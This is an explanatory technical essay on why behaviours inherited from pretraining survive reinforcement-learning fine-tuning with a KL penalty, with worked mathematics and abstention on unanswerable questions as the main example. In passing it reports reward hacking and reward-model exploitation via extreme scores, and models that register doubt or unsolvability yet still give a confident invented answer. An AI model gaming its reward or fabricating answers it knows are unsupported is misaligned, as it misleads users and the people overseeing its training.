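# Why Behaviours from Pretraining Survive Reinforcement Learning with a KL Penalty

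## What it means for a behaviour to survive training

A large language model is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train it in stages, and some behaviours from the first stage remain after the last, including some that the last stage should discourage. One of these is answering questions that have no answer. For example, a user might tell a model that x is positive and that cos(arctan x) = x, then ask for x² + y. The condition determines x² but not y. A reliable model would point this out, but many models give a number anyway.

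*Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) uses this problem as its illustration and describes training a small, openly available model, Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, not to invent answers. Before training, the model said "I don't know" to 9.4% of the unanswerable questions in the test set. The scoring rule gave nothing for an invented answer and up to a full point for an "I don't know" that named the missing information. After training, the model refused 68.1% of the unanswerable questions, but on almost a third it still did not give the refusal that earns points.

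One explanation for the remainder is that it comes from the base model, the model before conversational training. On this account, a question of this form usually comes with an answer in ordinary text, so a model that predicts text learns to supply one, and later training weakens this tendency without removing it. This explanation is plausible, but so are several others, and distinguishing them requires some definitions.

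### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token of a very large body of text, which produces the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages, gives an example of how the two kinds of model differ. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B wrote "George W. Bush" and then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

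Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes next. The model trains on example answers and learns the format of question and reply. In reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning, the model itself produces several answers to a prompt, and a grader gives each one a score, called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences, or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right. The model being trained is called the policy, which is a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and training on the policy's own samples is called on-policy training.

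Many RL set-ups also keep a frozen copy of an earlier model, called the reference model, and subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from it. The reference is often the SFT model, so a habit it already shows may come from SFT rather than pretraining. This applies to the 9.4% above, because an "Instruct" model has already learned from example conversations.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compared a true base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with successive versions of Tülu 3 trained from it, and measured how often each abstained when it should. SFT and a stage of preference training improved abstention on most kinds of question. On questions with missing context, such as a request for a dog's dose of medicine that omits the dog's weight, abstention fell sharply during SFT, possibly because the training examples contained few such questions. The last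 stage, RL with automatically checked answers, made abstention worse. In this family of models, then, some of the tendency to answer when they should abstain arose after pretraining.

### KL divergence

The usual measure of how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from its reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

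The sum runs over all possible answers $y$, and the divergence is in nats because the logarithms are natural. A policy identical to the reference has a divergence of zero. Suppose there are only two outcomes, answering and abstaining, and the reference model answers an unanswerable question 90% of the time. If training lowers that to 50%, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51 nats. The divergence is 1.03 nats if the policy answers 30% of the time, and ln 10, or 2.30 nats, if it always abstains.

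KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and RL penalties put the policy first. With the reference first, the 50% policy would be 0.37 nats away, and the policy that always abstains would be infinitely far away, because it gives zero probability to something the reference does often. Real models can give far more than two answers, so practitioners don't compute the sum directly. Instead, they sample answers from the policy and average the difference between each answer's log-probability under the policy and under the reference, as Lambert explains in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*. Sorting real answers into two bins, as in the example, can understate the full divergence but never overstate it.

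The KL penalty is this divergence multiplied by a penalty coefficient, β, which sets how much reward one nat costs. At β = 0.1 the move from 90% to 50% costs 0.05 of a point. If each invented answer forgoes 0.3 of a point, the same move gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so it pays. At β = 1 it costs 0.51 and does not pay, although the grader's view of invented answers is exactly the same. (The policy that best balances the two has an exact form, in which each answer's reference probability is scaled up or down according to its reward.)

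### Persistence as a measurable claim

Here, a trait is a recognisable feature of a model's answers whose frequency can be measured, such as inventing a citation or answering an unanswerable question. Its inherited frequency is how often it appears in the reference model's answers before RL fine-tuning. A trait's frequency depends on the prompts. The Qwen model that refused 9.4% of unanswerable questions on one test refused 30.0% on a second and 82.3% on a third, so a frequency means little without the set of questions used to measure it.

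The reward cost, c, is the average reward lost by an answer that shows the trait, compared with an otherwise similar answer that does not. Under the rule of Liang and colleagues, a bare "I don't know" to an unanswerable question earns 0.3 and a correct statement of what is missing adds 0.7, so c lies between 0.3 and 1. It also changed as training went on. When the original model refused, it identified the missing information 6.4% of the time, which puts c at about 0.34; for the final model the figure was 80.9%, and c comes to about 0.87. (These are rough values, because a different and stricter judge scored the clarifications during training.)

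A trait persists, then, if two conditions hold. First, it is more frequent after RL than reward alone would leave it. "Reward alone" means training the same network with the same scoring rule but no KL penalty, for as many steps as it takes, on prompts that elicit the trait. Second, the trait would have been less frequent after RL if pretraining had been different. Biologists call a related phenomenon phylogenetic inertia, in which ancestral traits remain in a lineage even though present conditions would favour others.

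Both claims are counterfactual, but experiments can provide evidence about them. The direct way to test the second is to change the pretraining text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%, and that the effects of such changes shrank but did not disappear during post-training, the stages after pretraining. This is good evidence that pretraining still matters at the end, but it does not by itself show that the surviving behaviour lowered reward, which is the first claim. A method that takes less compute is to alter the starting model just before RL. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to produce one chosen quotation in 20% of samples and random other quotations in the rest, so the experimenter sets how often the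 behaviour occurs before RL begins. Such a result is evidence about whether behaviour depends on the starting model, which pretraining only partly determines.

### Five explanations of a costly trait

If a trait seems to lower reward but is still present after RL, there are at least five possible explanations. They differ in what would make the trait rarer.

| Explanation | What would make the trait rarer | Persistence? |
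|---|---|---|
| The KL penalty holds the trait in place | A smaller β | Yes |
| Training stopped too soon | More steps, all else equal | Yes |
| Training never tested the trait | Prompts and samples on which the trait loses reward | Yes |
| The trait travels with something the reward favours | A change in the reward for its companion | No |
| The reward favours the trait itself | A different scoring rule for the trait | No |

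The "yes" entries also require the claim about pretraining to be true. If SFT introduced a habit and a KL penalty then preserved it, the habit was inherited from the SFT model, and changing the pretraining text may not affect it.

The unanswerable questions show how hard it is to assign a trait to one row. Liang and colleagues trained with a KL penalty, which may account for some of the invented answers that remained. But their main ablations change the training stages, the data and the reward while keeping β fixed, so we can't tell how much the penalty contributed without a run at a lower β. Some invented answers may also have remained because training stopped too soon. Abstention rose during RL, and a longer run would show whether it would keep rising.

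There is stronger evidence that a behaviour can survive because training does not test it. A model trained without unanswerable questions refused only 4.4% of them, less than the model it started from. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also found that teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions is straightforward and does not harm its other performance. If models stop answering such questions this easily once training includes them, the simplest explanation for the habit in many ordinary models is that their training left those questions out. The 4.4% refusal rate does not isolate the effect of this omission, however, because the scoring rule deducts a point for "I don't know" on an answerable question. Training on answerable questions alone therefore discourages abstention in general.

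Training can also fail to test a trait when the prompts are right but the policy never tries the alternative, because on-policy training can only reinforce answers that the policy samples. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, makes this point about reward hacking, or getting reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring. It argues that many current models probably finish RL without learning hacks that would have earned more reward, because they never found them, and so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model.

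The best evidence that a behaviour can survive because it is linked to a rewarded one comes from varying the penalty on false refusals. Without the penalty, Liang and colleagues' model refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions instead of 68.1%. It also refused 36.2% of answerable questions, up from 20.4%, and its accuracy on those fell from 57.2% to 46.1%. The model separates the two kinds of question imperfectly, so rewarding it for attempting answerable questions also sustains its attempts at unanswerable ones. With the penalty in place, it still attempted about a third of the unanswerable questions. At least some of those attempts were not due to inertia, because changing the reward eliminated them without any change to pretraining.

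The remaining possibility is that the trait does not lower the training reward at all, and only seems to because people are judging it by a different grader. A benchmark for abstention penalizes invented answers, but a checker that gives one point for a correct result and zero for everything else does not, so a guess can raise the reward and never lower it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that something similar explains their own results. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they came from, and the RL stage of Tülu 3, which rewarded correctness, also reduced abstention. An inherited habit that training merely leaves in place should not grow, so growth during RL suggests that the reward encourages the habit, either directly or as a side effect.

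### Skills and dispositions

Much of the research on what survives training concerns skills, meaning what a model can do, but answering unanswerable questions is a disposition, something a model tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes capabilities from propensities. Its list of 28 propensities includes "ultracrepidarianism", the tendency to express a view without the necessary information.

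The two call for different measurements. More of a skill is never worse, whereas a disposition can do damage in either direction: a model that never says "I don't know" fails the unanswerable questions, and one that always says it fails the rest. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into a formula for the probability of success on a task:

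$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the strength of the disposition, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, σ is the logistic curve that rises from 0 to 1, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off at the edges, and $A$ rescales the peak to 1. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, which leaves the standard model for a skill. Adding dispositions to skills improved predictions of how models would perform, but the instruments are still at an early stage. In the larger battery, Romero and colleagues had one model write test items for a target range and another rate them blind. The ratings matched the target exactly for 30.5% of items and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

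The distinction matters for persistence because reward generally favours skills, so their survival is rarely surprising. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) notes that studies of how RL changes behaviour have mostly dealt with mathematics and code, and cites one in which different base models ended RL with different amounts of self-checking and backtracking. The base model did affect the result there, but in a trait that helps to earn reward. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites both work in which pretrained behaviours proved harder to remove later than the reverse and work on performance in low-resource languages. Only the former bears on why a model keeps doing something that lowers its reward.

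Models seem to invent answers more because they are not inclined to refuse than because they lack the skill to. Liang and colleagues raised the original Qwen model's refusal rate from 9.4% to 59.2% without any training, by putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable and still fail to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues found models that expressed doubt in their written reasoning and then gave a definite answer.

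Base models pose the opposite problem, because they often fail to reply in the format a test requires. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a base model that could not give answers in the required format on a test of reasoning about false beliefs, but may have shown the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigned to alternative completions. The same problem affects tests of dispositions. If a base model rambles instead of answering a question or abstaining, counting its refusals would be little help in determining which of the two it leans towards. A fair comparison has to either put the question in a form the base model can continue or measure the probabilities directly.

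## How a KL penalty keeps behaviour that lowers reward

If RL fine-tuning maximised reward alone and ran until reward could rise no further, the policy would give only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, or only the answers tied for the highest score (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022, *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*). Any trait absent from those answers would disappear, however common it had been. With a KL penalty, the best policy can include traits that lower reward. How much of a trait remains depends on how common it was before RL, how much it lowers reward, and the penalty's weight, β.

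### The penalised objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for answer $y$. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Training averages this over many prompts. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers typically include the penalty because a policy that maximises a learned reward may exploit errors in the reward model. Preserving earlier behaviour is a side effect. The policy usually receives the reward once, at the end of the answer, but it receives a penalty at every token. Each token's penalty is β times the difference between its log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference. These differences add up to the log-ratio in the formula, because an answer's probability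 is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) finds the best policy with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard tool for maximising something under a constraint. Here the constraint is that the probabilities sum to 1, so we add $\lambda\left(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\right)$ to the objective. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

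$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging, $\ln \pi(y)$ equals $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to 1, gives the optimum:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

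Another proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, shows that no other policy does as well. Solving the last equation for $r(y)$ and substituting the result into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is zero when the policy equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

In the earlier example of an unanswerable question, the reference model answers 90% of the time. If abstaining scores 0, answering scores −0.3 and β is 0.1, the weights are 0.9 × e⁻³, or about 0.045, for answering and 0.1 for abstaining. Dividing each weight by their sum shows that the best policy still answers 31% of the time. Always abstaining would raise the reward by 0.09 but add 0.13 to the penalty. At β = 1, the best policy answers 87% of the time.

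### The Bayesian reading

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and then rescales the result. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ as the evidence, and the optimum as the posterior. To justify this, they define an event, "this answer is optimal", whose probability is $e^{r(y)}$ when no reward is positive and β is 1. Conditioning the reference model on that event gives the optimum above.

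A trait therefore survives when the prior strongly favours it and the evidence against it is weak. β sets how much a given difference in reward counts as evidence, so the same scores change the model more when β is small. Because the evidence consists only of scores, a grader that scores flattery higher provides evidence for flattering answers whether or not anyone wants them.

This interpretation applies to the target of training, which a trained network may not match. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that nobody yet understood when RL from human feedback amounts to conditioning a predictive model and when it does something more complicated.

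### What happens to one trait

Most traits cover a huge number of possible answers, since a model can invent a citation in countless ways. To find a trait's frequency at the optimum, we add up $\pi^*(y)$ over all the answers that show it. Write $p_0$ for the inherited frequency and $p^*$ for the frequency at the optimum. Dividing the total for answers with the trait by the total for answers without it cancels $Z$:

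$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{trait}\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid \text{no trait}\right]}$$

The left side is the trait's odds after training. The right side is its odds before training multiplied by a ratio of two averages over the reference model's answers. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) prove the version for two individual answers. Their log-odds at the optimum equal their log-odds under the reference model plus their difference in reward divided by β. Summing over answers gives the formula for a trait.

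In the simplest case, the trait lowers an answer's score by exactly c, and answers with and without it otherwise score alike. The second factor is then $e^{-c/\beta}$. The table gives the resulting frequencies at β = 0.1.

| Inherited frequency | c = 0.05 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
| 30% | 21% | 14% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 85% | 77% | 55% | 6% |
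| 99% | 98% | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 87% |

The penalty therefore preserves traits that lower reward only slightly and traits that appear in nearly every reference answer. At β = 0.1, a trait that appears in 30% of reference answers and lowers reward by half a point almost disappears, so if such a trait stayed near 30%, a penalty of this size could not be the reason. A trait falls to 50% when the amount it lowers reward equals β times the logarithm of its odds under the reference model. At β = 0.1, that amount is 0.22 for a trait that starts at 90% and 0.46 for one that starts at 99%. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the equivalent rule for single answers in a small simulation with two good answers, one scoring 0.75 and a rarer one scoring 1.0. The rule predicted that the preference would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and the trained policies switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

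Only the ratio of c to β matters, so these numbers would change with a different β. GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value. At that value, a difference of 0.1 in reward makes the better of two equally likely answers more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other, and a trait that started at 99% would fall below 0.5% if it lowered reward by just 0.01. Recipes use different values of β, and some have no penalty at all, so whether the explanation applies to a particular model depends on the recipe that produced it.

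Lowering β can suppress a trait that lowers reward, but not one that leaves reward unchanged. If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy is the same as under the reference model, whatever β is.

### Where a single reward cost misleads

The simple factor $e^{-c/\beta}$ can be badly wrong when scores vary, because the full formula averages exponentials of the scores, and the highest-scoring answers contribute most to those averages. Suppose that hedged answers to some question always score 0.5, while a tenth of confident answers score 1 and the rest score 0. Confident answers then score 0.4 lower on average. At β = 0.1, the simple factor would reduce their share from 30% to under 1%, but the full formula raises it from 30% to 86%. The optimum favours the few confident answers that are right, because they score higher than any hedged answer.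 Such a trait would not persist in the sense defined earlier, since optimising reward alone would also favour it.

The experiment by Liang and colleagues on unanswerable questions has this structure, because only a few of the original model's refusals named the missing information and so could earn the full point. If the original model were the reference, the penalty alone would need a β of about 0.18 to keep invented answers at the observed 32%. At β = 0.1, the rate would be below 1%. This calculation is rough, because it treats every refusal as one of two kinds and ignores the other questions in the training set.

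A trait's average frequency across prompts can hide how strongly the KL penalty preserves it, because the formula applies to each prompt separately. A trait with an overall frequency of 30% might appear in 30% of the answers to every prompt, or in 99.9% of the answers to three prompts in ten and almost never elsewhere. At c = 0.5 and β = 0.1, its overall frequency falls to 0.3% in the first case but only to about 26% in the second. A habit that looks occasional on average can therefore survive even when it lowers reward a lot, if particular prompts almost always trigger it. Measuring the frequency for each prompt would distinguish the two cases.

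### Why the penalty may not keep rare behaviour rare

It would be natural to assume that a penalty strong enough to preserve common habits also prevents new ones from appearing. But the cost of making a rare behaviour common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If the reference shows a behaviour once in a million answers, raising it to 50% takes

$$0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{10^{-6}} + 0.5\,\ln\frac{0.5}{1-10^{-6}} \approx 6.2 \text{ nats}$$

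over the whole answer. For an answer of 500 tokens that is about 0.012 nats per token. Raising the same behaviour to 1% takes only 0.08 nats.

The same KL penalty can preserve an old habit and let a new behaviour take over, depending on how much each changes the reward. Raising a one-in-a-million behaviour to a frequency of 50% takes 6.2 nats of KL divergence, which is a penalty of 0.62 points at β = 0.1. That frequency is optimal only if the behaviour scores 1.38 points more than the alternatives. A gap that large is possible with learned reward models that have no upper limit on their scores. With the same β, a habit that began at 99% and lowered the reward by 0.3 points would fall only to 83%. A checker that scores answers from 0 to 1 allows an advantage of at most 1 point, which would raise the one-in-a-million behaviour to about 2%. If β were halved to 0.05, that advantage would raise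 it to 99.8%, while a habit that began at 99% and lowered the reward by 0.2 points would still be at 64%.

The penalty is much better at preventing text that is almost impossible under the reference than at preventing rare but fluent behaviour, because amplifying the latter adds far less KL divergence. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for token strings that a reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, would score unusually highly. The best string was gibberish, with a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model they used as the reference. A policy that produced it in 1% of answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference, for a gain in average reward of only about 0.02.

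The direction of the KL divergence also matters. *ARMOR* (2026) notes that with the policy first, the penalty falls on samples that are unlikely under the reference, not on the omission of things the reference does. A policy can therefore narrow to a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided that the reference already produced them. Dropping a 30% trait completely, and sharing its probability among the other answers in proportion, gives a KL divergence of 0.36 nats. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every action with some probability under the reference keeps some at the exact optimum, though that probability may be far too small to matter.

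GX-Chen and colleagues dispute that the direction of the divergence causes narrowing. They show that a penalty in either direction can have a broad or narrow optimum, depending mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities. The worked numbers support this, since changing β alone, with the direction fixed, turns strong protection into almost none.

### When extreme rewards defeat the penalty

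The optimum exists only if $Z$ is finite. $Z$ is infinite if the reference model's rewards have a heavy tail, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction raises the total probability of answers scoring above a threshold $t$ to $k/t$, for some constant $k$. These answers add about $k$ to the average reward however large $t$ is, but as $t$ grows, the policy produces them less often and the divergence shrinks towards zero.

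A policy with a small KL divergence from the reference could still earn a huge reward from a tiny share of answers with extremely high scores. It would behave like the reference the rest of the time, so nearly all its inherited habits would survive. If the extreme scores are errors by the reward model, the policy is no more useful than the reference. A policy can therefore exploit the reward model even when its KL divergence is small.

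Kwa and colleagues show that these policies exist, but do not claim that training usually finds them. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Starling's scores on 16,000 samples from a chat model were roughly normal, which implies a light tail, and the other model's scores on random tokens were similar. Their search could not cover all possible strings, and later reward models may differ. A bounded reward, such as a checker's 0 or 1, rules out the problem. When errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, a weaker penalty leads to better answers, but Kwa and colleagues think real errors are probably not independent of it.

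### Does training reach the optimum?

The derivation describes the best possible policy, $\pi^*$, but nobody computes it for a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that algorithms such as PPO approximate it by repeatedly sampling answers, scoring them and updating the weights. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the gradient of the objective is also the gradient that reduces the policy's divergence from $\pi^*$. Training normally starts at the reference policy, so if it stops early, a trait that lowers reward tends to remain more common than the formula predicts. This excess comes from the short training rather than the penalty.

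Some indirect evidence suggests that real runs stay near the predicted path. Korbak and colleagues cite a finding by Bai and colleagues that reward during training rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and say that the Bayesian account does not yet explain it. But if the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimum for each β gains exactly $\sigma\sqrt{2D}$ in reward, where $D$ is the KL divergence. A policy that passed through the optima for smaller and smaller β would therefore show the same square-root pattern. This evidence is weak because a policy that gained less reward for the same divergence could produce a curve of the same shape.

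Some set-ups also adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, as Kwa and colleagues mention. How well the penalty protects a trait then depends on the other changes that training rewards. If those changes raise reward a lot, they will account for most of the divergence, and a habit that lowers reward only slightly is likely to remain.

### Can the network change one trait alone?

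The derivation assumes that the probability of each answer to each prompt can be adjusted separately. A network uses the same weights for all of them, and Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unable to represent the target distribution. Changing one trait can then change another.

Suppose that β = 0.1 and 30% of training prompts are unanswerable. Answering those lowers reward by 0.5, while answering the other 70% raises it by 0.2. If the network could tell the two kinds of prompt apart, an inherited 30% frequency of answering the unanswerable ones would fall to 0.3%. If it had to answer both kinds equally often, answering would lower reward by an average of only 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.01, and the frequency would fall to 28%. Real networks fall between these cases, as the false refusals in the experiment by Liang and colleagues showed. A trait that survives even though it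 seems to lower reward too much for the KL penalty to preserve it may therefore be linked to a behaviour that raises reward.

An unreachable target also makes the effect of lowering β harder to predict. The formula implies that a smaller β removes traits that lower reward without changing the relative frequencies of equally rewarded answers. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards of 0 or 1 and argues that, when the network can't represent the ideal distribution over valid outputs, a small β pushes it towards producing just a few of them. Training could then remove many harmless inherited traits along with the one that lowers reward. This prediction is qualitative and doesn't specify how small β must be for a particular model.

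### Does the code apply the intended penalty?

Programs estimate the KL divergence from sampled answers, but a good estimate of the divergence does not guarantee a good estimate of its gradient, which determines how the penalty changes the weights. The policy affects the divergence through both the log-ratio for each sample and which samples it produces. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that code which simply differentiates the estimate misses the second effect. With the plain log-ratio, the remaining gradient averages to zero, so the penalty does not move the policy towards the reference on average, even though the program reports a penalty and a value of β.

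Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A Comedy of Estimators* by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with β between 0.05 and 1. Differentiating the log-ratio often made training unstable. When training stayed stable, the models performed about as well as they did without a penalty, as the theory predicts. Subtracting the log-ratio from the reward, without differentiating it, gives the correct gradient on average when training is on-policy, and training with this version was stable.

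A popular alternative has a different optimum. It adds the term $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y) - 1$ to the log-ratio to make the estimate less noisy, and GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, differentiates the result. For a single choice, Tang and Munos show that this penalises the divergence with the reference first, and that the policy converges to

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

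where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. With β = 0.1 and c = 0.5, a trait at 30% falls to about 5% instead of 0.3%, and a trait at 99% falls to about 20% instead of 40%. This penalty gives more protection to a costly trait of middling frequency and less to a near-universal one. Because the frequency of a very costly trait falls roughly as 1/c and not exponentially, a small residue is also much easier to explain.

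These figures are only a guide for full answers. The usual code applies the penalty to each token of text sampled from the policy, and Tang and Munos find that the combined update is not the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers. Shah and colleagues found that this version trained stably but performed worse than the correct one. At β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions outside the training domain with the correct version than with the GRPO-style penalty. These tests measured skills, so the results do not show how much of any disposition each version preserves.

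A published β is therefore not enough to work out how strongly training preserved a trait, because code with the same β may apply the intended penalty, a different one or none. One experiment on models with known pretraining data varied β and kept the rest of training fixed, which measures the effect of the penalty as the code applies it.

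## How behaviour survives without a penalty

Without a KL penalty, RL would eventually remove almost any trait that lowers reward on the training prompts. A trait that lowers reward can still survive, because real runs end and cover only some of the prompts a model will receive. Its survival depends on how long training lasts, how often the policy samples an alternative, and whether the training prompts bring the trait out.

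### Stopping early can act like a penalty

Consider an idealised form of training in which each step multiplies every answer's probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. With step size η, the policy after $t$ steps is

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{\eta t\, r(y)}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $Z_t$ does the rescaling. This is the optimum for a KL penalty with $\pi_0$ as the reference and ηt in place of 1/β. A run with η = 0.01 that stops after 1,000 steps has ηt = 10, so it ends at the same policy as a fully converged run with β = 0.1. A trait that began at 90% and lowers reward by 0.2 ends at 55% in both cases. The penalised policy would stay there, whereas another 4,000 steps without a penalty would take the trait below 0.1%.

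In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early experiment at OpenAI, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against one reward model and scored its answers with a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the size of the KL penalty. A penalty only made the gold score level off earlier, an effect they compared to early stopping. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The idealised update predicts this for the early part of a run, when the divergence is about $(\eta t)^2\sigma^2/2$, where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the starting policy.

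This is only indirect evidence about traits, because two policies with the same gold score and the same divergence can have different habits. Gao and colleagues also warned that the result might be sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO, the algorithm they used, limits how fast the policy moves away from its recent versions even when β is zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) re-examines their main finding, that the gold score rises with the divergence and then declines. That decline gives developers a reason to stop early whether or not they use a penalty.

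### Ordinary gradient steps

Real training follows the gradient of the reward with respect to the network's weights, and this changes the result. In the simplest case, training adjusts a single number, the log-odds $z$ of showing the trait, and the trait's frequency is $p = \sigma(z)$. The average reward is then $-cp$ plus a constant. Differentiating with respect to $z$ gives the rate at which plain policy gradient changes the log-odds:

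$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -c\,p(1-p)$$

Time here is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. (If the two options have separate adjustable scores, everything happens twice as fast, but the comparisons below stay the same.)

Under the idealised update, the log-odds fall at the same rate whatever the trait's frequency. Under plain policy gradient, the factor $p(1-p)$ makes the fall very slow when nearly every answer shows the trait. Integrating gives the time needed to go from frequency $p_a$ to $p_b$:

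$$T = \frac{F(p_a) - F(p_b)}{c}, \qquad F(p) = 2\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{2p-1}{p(1-p)}$$

Going from 70% to 30% takes about 7/c units of time. Going from 99% to 50% takes about 108/c, of which about 95/c is spent going from 99% to 90%.

Suppose a run with plain policy gradient stops once it has reduced one trait from 70% to 30%. A second trait that lowers reward by the same amount would have fallen only from 99% to 98.9%. Under the idealised update, or the KL penalty that matches it, the second trait would fall to 94.8%. Early stopping under plain policy gradient therefore preserves near-universal traits better than a KL penalty that has the same effect on traits of moderate frequency.

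Change is also slow when a trait is already rare. Reducing a trait from 1% to 0.1% takes about 905/c, so a trait that training has mostly suppressed can persist at a low frequency for a long time.

### Why RL needs variation

The factor $p(1-p)$ reflects something general about these methods, which learn by comparing the rewards of different answers to the same prompt. If every answer earns about the same reward, the comparison gives no direction, even when all the answers are bad. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove that the gradient for a prompt is at most

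$$6\,L\,\gamma\,\mathrm{STD}^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the maximum length of the answer, γ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's answers. They name reversing an existing behaviour as a case where this matters. Variety in wording does not help if every version loses the same reward.

Razin and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 and T5-base, two small, older models. In three of seven text-generation datasets, many prompts had almost no variation in reward although their average reward was well below the best possible, and RL raised the reward on these prompts little. The Adam optimiser did not solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, to which these prompts still contribute almost nothing. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and rewarding randomness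 did not solve it either. A short period of SFT before RL worked better. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the inputs let RL reach 96% of the reward it reached after SFT on all of them.

GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If a trait appears in 99% of answers, 92% of groups of eight will show it in every answer. If nothing else affects the reward, every answer in those groups gets the same reward, so they produce no update. The share of such groups falls to 43% for a trait that appears in 90% of answers, and to 6% for one that appears in 70%. With groups of 64, a trait that appears in 99% of answers still shows up in every answer in just over half of the groups.

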